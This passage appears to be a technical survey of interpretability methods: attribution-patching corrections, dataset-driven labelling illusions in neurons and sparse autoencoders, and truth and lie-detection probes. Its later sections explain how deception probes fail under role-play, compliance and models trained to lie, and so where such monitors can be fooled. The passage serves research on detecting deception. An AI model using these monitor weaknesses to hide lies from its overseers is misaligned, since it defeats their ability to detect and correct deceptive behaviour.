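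RelP, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, also changes the backward pass. It borrows rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method. At an activation function, it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. For example, SiLU, an activation function common in current models, has a slope of zero at an input of −1.28, where its output is −0.28 and the ratio is therefore 0.22. If a patch raises the input to 2, the output rises by 2.04. The slope predicts no change, while the ratio predicts a rise of 0.71, which is too small but still gives the neuron a nonzero score. With a ReLU and a negative input, the output is zero, so the ratio is also zero and the false negative remains.

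To test GIM, Edin and colleagues ranked the representations in each layer and replaced them one after another with layer averages. If the ranking is good, the model's output should change a lot when the replacement starts from the top and only a little when it starts from the bottom. In the early layers of Llama-3.2 1B, GIM did clearly better than attribution patching, integrated gradients and the softmax step of AtP\*, but integrated gradients was slightly ahead in the middle and late layers.

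Other models and datasets showed similar patterns, although Edin and colleagues chose the temperature using one of the models and two of the datasets in their study. When they scored input tokens, the temperature rule helped most models but sometimes made the results worse for Qwen-2.5 1.5B, and they couldn't establish why. They also concede they haven't shown that handling redundancy is what makes GIM more faithful.

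Zhang and Wang found almost the opposite. They checked both methods' scores against the effect of patching each head separately. GIM's scores were significantly less accurate than those from ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task combinations, and GIM recovered fewer of the most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons.

The tests in the two papers can favour different methods. Suppose the metric is $1-(1-a)(1-b)+0.1c$, with all three components equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching components one at a time gives $c$ an effect of −0.1 and the other two no effect, so $c$ ranks first. A method that credits redundant components might rank $a$ and $b$ above $c$. Removing components cumulatively in the order $c, a, b$ produces losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1, which average 0.43. The order $a, b, c$ produces losses of 0, 1 and 1.1, which average 0.70. The test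 used by Edin and colleagues therefore favours the second ranking, while Zhang and Wang would count any nonzero score for $a$ or $b$ as an error.

Halving gradients also changes the size of the scores, which lowers GIM's results when they are judged on numerical accuracy. Scale alone can't explain the missing heads, because multiplying every score by the same number wouldn't reorder them. Neither paper checks whether the heads that GIM ranks higher are redundant, so the explanation fits the results but is unproven.

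### Adding a second-order term

Zhang and Wang keep activation patching as the target and add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat I_{\text{HVP}}(c) = \nabla m\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The full matrix would be very large, but the formula uses only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$, which the analyst can compute by differentiating $\nabla m\cdot\delta$ with one more backward pass.

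The second-order term doesn't always improve the estimate. In the test case, it raises the predicted fall from 0.020 to 0.098, which is still nine times too small. For the reverse patch, from −2 to 6, the starting slope alone comes within about 4% of the true rise, but adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 3.40, almost four times too large.

Dividing the patch into $K$ steps and reapplying the second-order formula at the start of each reduces the error. With five steps from 6 to −2, the predicted fall is 0.920, which is 5% too large. If the second derivatives vary smoothly, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. The error of integrated gradients with $K$ midpoints shrinks at the same rate, so there is no general reason to expect the second-order method to be more accurate for the same amount of computation.

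Zhang and Wang tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters on IOI, factual completion and Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. The corrupted prompts swap names in IOI and replace one token with a random one in the other two tasks. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The HVP columns give results for one and five steps, and integrated gradients (IG) uses ten points on a separate path for each head.

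| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, 1 step | HVP, 5 steps | IG | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 75.07 |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 | 39.65 |
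| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 24.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 | 63.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 | 25.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | 30.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – | 71.35 |
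| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – | 21.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – | 89.50 |

One step helped everywhere except on IOI in Pythia-410M, where the change in activation was too large for a second-order expansion and the error more than doubled. Five steps reduced that error to 18%. On most IOI tasks, five steps removed most of the error, but gains on factual completion were small. For heads, Zhang and Wang report one-step reductions of 72–90%, but those figures are medians over all heads, including the many with little effect. The table shows smaller gains for most of the heads that an analyst would care about.

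Integrated gradients on a separate path for each head should converge to the activation patching result, yet it was still wrong by 64% on facts in Pythia-410M. On IOI in the same model, increasing the number of points from 10 to 35 raised its error from 17.26% to 18.47%, so too few points can't easily explain the remaining error. The integrated quantity may differ from the one that activation patching measured, in which case none of these methods could bring the error to zero.

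With equal compute, five-step HVP and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and HVP did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang also report that HVP beat integrated gradients on Pythia-410M IOI with less than a third of the compute. However, that comparison uses the 35-point version of integrated gradients, which did worse than the ten-point version despite using more compute.

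The clearest individual success is head 4.11 in GPT-2 small. Its true effect on IOI was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a circuit made of the 26 top-ranked heads would leave it out. One HVP step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Zhang and Wang call the head a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues listed it as a Previous Token Head.

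Zhang and Wang say the method takes little enough compute for large models because two backward passes can correct all components at once, but the theory only covers correcting each component separately. A joint Hessian-vector product also includes interactions between components. For example, if the metric is $ab$ and both activations go from 1 to 0, ordinary attribution patching correctly gives $a$ an effect of −1. The joint correction adds 0.5 and changes the score to −0.5, the same value as on EAP-IG's joint path. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show that the correction can still work at that scale.

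### Can the second-order term identify bad scores?

Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat I(c)|}$$

A value of $\tilde R$ near zero suggests that the estimate is safe. The recommended procedure is to screen every component with attribution patching, flag those with a high $\tilde R$ and correct only those. In the saturated test case, $\tilde R$ is about 4, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3, so the screen would correctly flag the component, although a single correction would leave the estimate far too low.

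On Pythia-410M, the score had an AUC of 0.70 for detecting bad estimates (those with errors above 50%), meaning a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher $\tilde R$ than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the threshold of 0.3, the score caught 89% of the bad estimates but flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had bad estimates.

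When Zhang and Wang divided components into quarters by the size of the activation change, the AUC exceeded 0.97 in every quarter except the one with the smallest changes. They found the same pattern when they grouped components by true effect. The overall AUC can be much lower because it includes the weakest quarter and also compares components from different groups. An analyst can measure the activation change before activation patching but not the true effect, so only the first grouping can help decide which scores to trust.

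The proposed order of work saves less computation than it seems to. Computing $\tilde R$ already requires $\delta^\top H\delta$, and half of that number is the one-step correction, so every component with a score can be corrected without extra computation. Flagging is useful for deciding which components should get several steps or an actual patch.

### Does the error arise locally or downstream?

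Zhang and Wang conclude that the main error comes from later layers and that earlier corrections failed because they addressed only nonlinearity at the patched component. Their evidence concerns MLP neurons. For a neuron with input $z$ and activation function $f$, they compared the second derivative of the whole metric with $f''(z)$. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66 and had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting estimates with $f''(z)$ alone produced errors above 750%.

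The chain rule shows why this comparison can't settle the matter. If the neuron's output is $a = f(z)$, then

$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2} = \frac{dm}{da}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2m}{da^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

The first term contains the neuron's own curvature, scaled by the response of later layers, and the second contains the later layers' own curvature. Using $f''(z)$ alone omits the scaling, so two neurons with the same $f''(z)$ could have very different effects on the metric even if every later layer were perfectly linear. A near-zero correlation therefore doesn't rule out a purely local cause.

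Another of their results supports the local explanation for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they patched neuron inputs and 4.3% when they patched neuron outputs. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4% and 6.2%. Patching the output removes the neuron's own activation function from the estimate but leaves all the later layers in place. For attention heads, however, Zhang and Wang patched the outputs, which have already passed through the softmax, so any error must arise downstream. They didn't score queries and keys, which come immediately before the softmax.

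These results therefore don't count against AtP\*, whose main correction is for queries and keys and uses an exact softmax instead of a second derivative. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* and RelP out of the main table because those methods score different units. They included their own version of AtP\* in a smaller test on Pythia-410M, with 20 prompts. The median error for heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\*, 2.6% with GIM and 1.0% with HVP. But they describe GradDrop as suppressing components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues block every layer in turn. If Zhang and Wang's code follows their description, they tested a different method. GIM also did better than attribution patching in this test, perhaps because a median over all heads depends less on the few with large effects.

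### Results on a shared benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has a track for locating circuits as well as the one for causal variables. A method scores the connections, and the evaluator builds circuits of increasing size from the highest-scoring ones and measures the task metric for each circuit. MIB summarizes the results with CPR, the area under the curve of recovered performance (higher is better), and CMD, the area between that curve and the full model's performance (lower is better). In the original comparison, attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best.

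Zhang and Wang ran the public test with EAP, EAP-IG and their own corrections on six combinations of model and task. Five-step HVP beat EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of the six. For GPT-2 on IOI, the CPR was 1.19 for EAP, 1.83 for EAP-IG and 2.24 for five-step HVP. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on IOI, where EAP-IG had the highest CPR (3.29, against 2.15 for five-step HVP) and EAP had the lowest CMD.

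A CPR above 1 means that the circuits, averaged over sizes, show the behaviour more strongly than the model does. This can happen because a circuit gets a higher CPR by keeping connections that raise the metric and leaving out those that lower it, such as the outputs of Negative Name Mover Heads. A CPR of 3.29 is therefore weak evidence that the circuit works the way the model does, and CMD is a better guide for finding a faithful circuit. Five-step HVP is the strongest method in these runs, but they don't include GIM, RelP or methods that learn which connections to keep.

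### Checking the list, and what the check can miss

All of these methods produce estimates, so the highest-ranked components still need checking with activation patching, which takes one forward pass per component and prompt pair. Guided-AP, which Zhang and Wang developed with Minxing Zheng in 2026, uses a few exact activation patching results to learn the systematic errors of attribution patching and correct the remaining estimates.

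Kramár and colleagues calculate a statistical bound on the effects of components too far down the list to check. They set aside the top 1,024 components and repeatedly patch random subsets of the rest. For each component, they subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the component's own effect. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ for which a $t$-test rules out an effect of size $\theta$ or larger for every remaining component at the chosen confidence level.

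The AtP\* paper reports upper bounds, at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence, on the effect of any component that AtP\* missed in Pythia-12B. In one case, sampling subsets of components revealed the largest missed component fairly early. In another, which covered many prompt pairs, AtP\* had missed nothing large, and the bound kept falling as the number of sampled subsets grew. That bound took much less computation than checking 1,024 components on each pair.

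A low bound doesn't rule out redundancy. Suppose the metric is again $1-(1-a)(1-b)$ and each random subset contains each component with a probability of 1%. Subsets that contain $a$ also contain $b$ only 1% of the time, so their average effect is −0.01, while subsets without $a$ have no effect. The procedure's estimates are correct in that $a$ and $b$ each do almost nothing on their own, but patching both lowers the metric from 1 to 0.

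The same difficulty arises with two keys that share a head's attention. GIM or EAP-IG might correctly rank both highly, but an analyst who then checked them one at a time would measure no effect and remove them as false positives.

Patching both keys together would reveal their importance. But testing every pair of heads takes 10,296 patches per prompt pair in GPT-2 small and 523,776 in Llama-3.1-8B, and testing every larger group is infeasible. An analyst therefore has to guess which components to patch together. Positions that receive large weights from the same head are natural candidates, since the softmax redistributes attention among them. No equally simple rule identifies components that replace one another across layers.

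## How can a narrow dataset give a neuron or probe a false meaning?

Better gradients help find the components that matter, but an analyst still has to work out what each one responds to. Analysts usually run a large collection of text through the model, gather the passages that activate a unit most, and name what those passages share. They now often have another language model do the naming, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, prompts the labelling model to describe the pattern common to all the examples in one or two sentences, though it also tells the model to say when the pattern is unclear.

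A neuron's label can only reflect what the dataset contains. If the dataset contains only pictures of animals, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars will look like a cat neuron. A narrow dataset can also suggest a meaning that has little to do with the neuron. If every document is a recipe, the top passages for any neuron will be recipes, and the labelling model may well label it a cooking neuron.

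### An illusion in BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that a neuron can seem to mean different things in different datasets. The study examined BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and books. BERT's last layer represents each sentence as a vector, and the researchers treated each entry of that vector as a neuron. For a given neuron and corpus, annotators read the sentences that activated the neuron most and looked for a pattern. They gave neuron 221 a confident label in each of three corpora, but the three labels were incompatible.

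Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences they read for 25 neurons and 82% of those for 33 random directions. The neurons did no better than random directions, so their 80% rate is not good evidence that they mean something. When the sentences were chosen at random, annotators found a pattern in only 4 of 29 sets (14%). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. The interval for 4 in 29 would be roughly 5% to 31%, so the gap between random sentences and random directions is real.

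Neurons did better than random directions in InceptionV1, but no activation function acts on the entries of BERT's final vectors, so training probably put little pressure on features to align with those entries.

The labels also changed a lot between corpora. With four corpora and a pattern in 80% of the sets, a neuron would have about 3.2 sets with a pattern. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, so most of those patterns differed from one another.

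Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to geometry. Sentences from different corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space, and nearby sentences tend to be similar. Write a sentence from corpus $k$ as $x = \mu_k + z$, where $\mu_k$ is the corpus average and $z$ is the sentence's difference from it. Its activation along a direction $v$ is

$$v\cdot x = v\cdot \mu_k + v\cdot z$$

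The first term is the same for every sentence in the corpus, so only $v\cdot z$ affects the ranking. The top sentences therefore lie at one edge of that corpus's region, and being close together, they are often similar. In another corpus, the same direction points to a different edge, with different sentences. Every direction has such an edge, which is why random directions did so well. The 14% for random sentences suggests that people's readiness to see patterns also contributed, but only slightly.

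Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish between directions that track a concept locally (in one part of the vector space), throughout a single dataset, or globally (in any text). Looking at the sentences from one corpus that activate a direction most strongly isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Testing the label on a second corpus can refute a global claim, but if the label passes, other kinds of text remain untested.

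### Do newer units and labelling methods avoid it?

Each SAE feature is supposed to have one meaning, so its label should be more likely to hold on other datasets. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared two large text collections, the Pile and RPJv2, using an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. Many features were less active on RPJv2, but the active ones were about equally interpretable. This is mildly reassuring, but a feature could be equally interpretable in both collections and still have a different meaning in each. BERT's neurons also produced clear patterns in each corpus, but those patterns disagreed.

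A feature that never activates in the chosen corpus can't be labelled or scored, so the choice of corpus introduces a selection bias, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* notes. Analysts often call such a feature dead, but their text may just lack its trigger. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) describes a Gemma feature that had been considered dead. The words the feature promotes suggested that it related to video games and their mechanics, and the researchers activated it with text on that theme.

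Labels can also be much too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of such labels, described as web development instructions. Text written to match that description didn't activate the feature at all. The feature responded to code in Dart, a programming language. Another feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Its label, "third-person singular verbs", fitted those examples but was too broad.

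Some scoring methods fail to penalise labels that are too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs, which appear in 1% of inputs, while animals of any kind appear in 5%. An analyst tests the label "animals" on the neuron's top 100 inputs and 100 random ones. All the top inputs and about five of the random ones match the label, so its correlation with the neuron is about 0.96. But across the whole dataset, only a fifth of the inputs that match the label activate the neuron. The F1 score, which combines this precision with the share of activating inputs that match the label, is 0.33. Oikarinen found that correlation on top and random inputs fails a test in which extra inputs are marked as matching the concept, whereas F1 passes. Oikarinen also advises confirming explanations on several datasets.

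The strongest activations can mislead even within one corpus. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that when Llama processes news articles, a neuron's activations for each topic form roughly a bell curve, and different topics can occupy different parts of the neuron's range. Looking only at the strongest activations would reveal just the topic at the top of that range. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) examined a model that researchers already knew had learned a bias. Examples from the middle of the activation range showed the bias, but the top examples didn't.

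### How a probe can be right for the wrong reason

A probe starts from a label instead of searching for one. The analyst collects, say, true and false statements, records the model's activations $h$ on each, and fits a classifier such as

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Training rewards only agreement with the labels. If some other property agrees with them on 95% of the statements, a probe that reads that property is 95% accurate. If it agrees on all of them, no accuracy measured on that dataset can distinguish the two.

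Truth probes are the best-studied case, because a probe that detects truth could work as a lie detector. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested each probe on a topic it had not seen. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the topic and layer. They kept the best of ten probes each time, which inflates these figures.

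They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

For the last column, the training data included the original facts and negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned another feature that accompanies truth in the training sets. A probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 18% on the negated facts, so negation did change the tested probes' output, but not enough.

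Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in 2024. In their account, a statement's activation is approximately

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ tracks truth in general, while $t_P$ reverses under negation. In affirmative statements the two always move together, so a simple probe trained on those reads their sum. If the directions are at right angles, its score relative to the average is

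$$\tau\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + p\,\lVert t_P\rVert^2\big)$$

For negated statements, the score has the wrong sign whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes $t_P$ from the average difference between true and false statements, leaving $t_G$.

This also means that the poor result in the last column of the table doesn't show that LLaMA lacks a general representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 others, so only about 3% of the training data discouraged the probe from relying on $t_P$.

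Their conceptual objection is harder to answer. A probe needs training statements that people can label confidently, and the true ones also tend to be commonly believed, verifiable online or socially acceptable to assert. Adding debatable statements would separate these properties from truth, but then nobody could be sure of the labels. Wrong labels can even favour a probe that tracks common belief instead of truth. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's dataset counts the false but widely believed claim that humans have five senses as a fact.

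### Looking for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to avoid the problem by using no labels. Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They answer each question with both "Yes" and "No", record the activations for each version, and train a probe to minimise

$$\big[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

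The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 every time. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both. The probe's accuracy was often above 80%.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy both by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$ makes both terms zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so they tested which probes training finds in practice.

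In one experiment, the Chinchilla model was given film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two standard clustering methods identified the sentiment well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50% when it was added. The clustering methods reliably identified the word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values. A probe trained with sentiment labels still worked, so the model's activations still contained the sentiment, but the added word was more prominent.

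The probes also predicted the opinion of a character called Alice when the prompt mentioned whether she thought the review was positive or negative. This looks like a serious problem for lie detection, because a language model has to represent what many different people believe. But Farquhar and colleagues admit that they don't know whether the probes detect Alice's opinion. Each pair ends with "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other, so a probe could instead detect whether that last word matches the one in the sentence about Alice.

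In a third experiment, Alice's view was only implied by examples, in which she answered correctly except when a text was about a company. Almost half the CCS probes then predicted a wrong answer for companies, while the clustering methods mostly still gave the right topic. Ordinary wording also affected results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where instructions to interpret each question literally raised accuracy. It's unclear why a probe for the model's knowledge should need such instructions.

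Levinstein and Herrmann got 50–57% accuracy from CCS on plain statements and their negations. In two of the three layers they report, the probes gave nearly every affirmative statement a probability close to 1 and nearly every negated one a probability close to 0. Burns and colleagues had anticipated this problem and rescaled each group's activations to the same average and spread. Rescaling can't remove every difference between the groups, and the reported probes had a hidden layer that could use the remaining differences.

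Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Both positions are guesses about the number of such features.

### Recent tests of truth and lie probes

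Recent studies have clarified which changes break a truth probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements without changing their meaning, across four model families and four datasets, and found that true and false statements became harder to separate as the wording grew less like typical training text. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a change of register did little harm, but negation did a lot, as did a change of corpus, even from one collection of exam questions to another.

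When a probe fails to transfer to a new dataset, the activations may still contain the information it was trained to find. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether an answer is correct, and found that linear probes still did well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The relationship between correctness and the activations changed from one dataset to another.

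Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how badly a probe's score can mislead about what the probe detects. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. With a rival, they are always opposite. The probe is usually scored by its AUC, which here measures how well it ranks cases with a true bit of 1 above those with a true bit of 0. On rival conversations, a probe with an AUC of $A$ for the true bit must have an AUC of $1-A$ for the prescribed answer.

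In a Gemma model trained to play the game, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. A researcher who saw only the first result could easily conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. Jayabahu notes that the second probe also had about twice as much data and may read a copy of the bit from the prompt, so the result concerns what a probe can recover, not what the model believes. Ally-trained probes also don't always reverse. Their AUCs were 0.815 and 0.969 in two models that gave rivals the same answer every time.

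Retraining a probe for each condition creates another problem. On one version of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.080 with rivals, while a probe trained on a different version had an AUC of 0.986. Both had a perfect AUC with allies.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as an ordinary assistant and others in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The user still receives a false answer when a model plays a flat-earther, even though the developer of a deception probe could reasonably object that this isn't deception.

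In the original data, the prompt alone reveals whether the answer is true, because only the role-play prompts lead to false ones. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same role-play prompt. They added three tests in which truth runs against a property that might accompany it:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples reward false answers, so the false answer is the more probable one.
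- **Persona's belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, and may or may not say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct, and "[11]", which follows the instruction.

The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means the probe always ranks true answers above false ones and 0 means it always does the opposite.

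| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Same role-play prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false facts, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
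| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes ranked obedient false answers above disobedient true ones. The exception, built from answers to the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 for compliance but 0.000 for the persona's belief. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar result in the same Llama model. Probes that transferred well among five types of truth did poorly when the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the instruction.

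Bürger helped develop both the fact-trained probes and the new probe. The new probe's training data include questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, followed by either a correct or an incorrect answer, and the label depends only on whether the answer is factually correct. The perfect score for compliance is therefore unsurprising, as the paper acknowledges. The score of 0.976 under the same role-play prompt is more informative, and the new probe stayed above 0.9 in both role-play conditions on all three models.

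The three properties don't explain every failure. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests, but its AUC with the shared role-play prompt was 0.171. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are probably other confounds, some of which could affect their own probe.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) had already reported limits of the "Did you lie?" probe it introduced. Cooney tested four detectors on 13 models trained to lie. The models' written reasoning was first checked to confirm that they believed the opposite of what they said. The three detectors that didn't read this reasoning did much worse on these models than on models told to lie in a prompt. The new probe kept the most signal, but Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

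More varied training text helps. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on neutral text failed after trivial changes of style, but adding only four styles to the training text made them work on unseen styles. The probes still detected prompts that called for deception, rather than deception by the model. Such a probe could be useful in a monitor if it were labeled as a detector of those prompts.

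### The text that trains a sparse autoencoder

The dataset used to train an SAE affects both which features it learns and how they are labelled. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, one from the Pile (mostly web text and documents) and the other from LmSys (chatbot conversations).

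One experiment compared how well two sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one trained on chat data and the other on the Pile, could represent a model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. A single feature from the chat-trained SAE reconstructed this direction better than 32 features from the Pile-trained one. This gap would have been hard to predict from general measures, since the two SAEs captured 81% and 75% of the variance in activations on chat text.

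Frequency is the likely reason. If a feature's concept occurs with frequency $f$, and the feature reduces the loss by $\Delta$ each time, it reduces the average loss by $f\Delta$. An SAE with a limited number of features will tend to keep those with the largest $f\Delta$. Harmful requests to a chatbot are rare in the Pile, although harmful subjects aren't. The closest feature there seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, and an analyst who expected to find a refusal feature could easily mislabel it as one.

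The choice of training text affected how well the SAEs represented the refusal direction more than the choice of model did. An SAE trained on chat text run through the base model, before its chat training, represented that direction better than one trained on the Pile run through the chat model. But Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of text and model, so chance could have changed the size of the difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because chat text did better with both models.

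Training on even narrower text may not help. When a reader of *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* asked whether a dataset could be too narrow, the reply was a guess that very narrow text would make feature splitting worse.

SAE features also don't seem to protect a probe from a change of dataset. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes on eight datasets whose prompts had been altered, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes built on SAE features often did worse than ordinary ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that they transferred inconsistently to new domains.

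### Is the model wrong, or only the label?

A confounded dataset can hide a fault in the model, an unused representation or a mistake by the analyst. Suppose a model classifies film reviews, and in the analyst's dataset every positive review is long and every negative one is short. The analyst finds a unit that is active on all the positive reviews. Testing the unit on a short positive review would help to show whether it responds to sentiment or to length.

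| Situation | Unit on a short positive review | Effect of patching the unit | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges reviews by length, using this unit | Inactive | Changes the answer | Wrong |
| The unit tracks length, but the model judges by sentiment elsewhere | Inactive | None | Right |
| The unit tracks sentiment and the model uses it, but the analyst calls it a length unit | Active | Changes the answer | Right |

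The patching column is idealised, because backup components can hide a unit's effect and a patch along a dormant direction can create one.

The known bias in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* belongs in the first row. The researchers found examples that broke the misleading pattern and trained the model further on them, which improved its performance on the groups it had handled badly. Correcting a label would not have helped those groups. The feature that responds to "Hates" in film titles needs only a better label, as far as anyone has shown.

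Most of the probe results can't be assigned to a row. "Banana" and "Shed" were prominent in Chinchilla's activations, but Farquhar and colleagues only measured what probes could read. They didn't test whether the word affected the model's own judgement of the review. Jayabahu has the same reservation about the secret bit. Chat models follow instructions, so they presumably use some representation of compliance, but we can't tell from the AUCs whether the lie probes detected that representation.

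Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference between what a probe can extract and what a model uses with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about stocks. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice. These forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own predictions. A probe can likewise turn a model's activations into accurate answers that play no part in what the model does.

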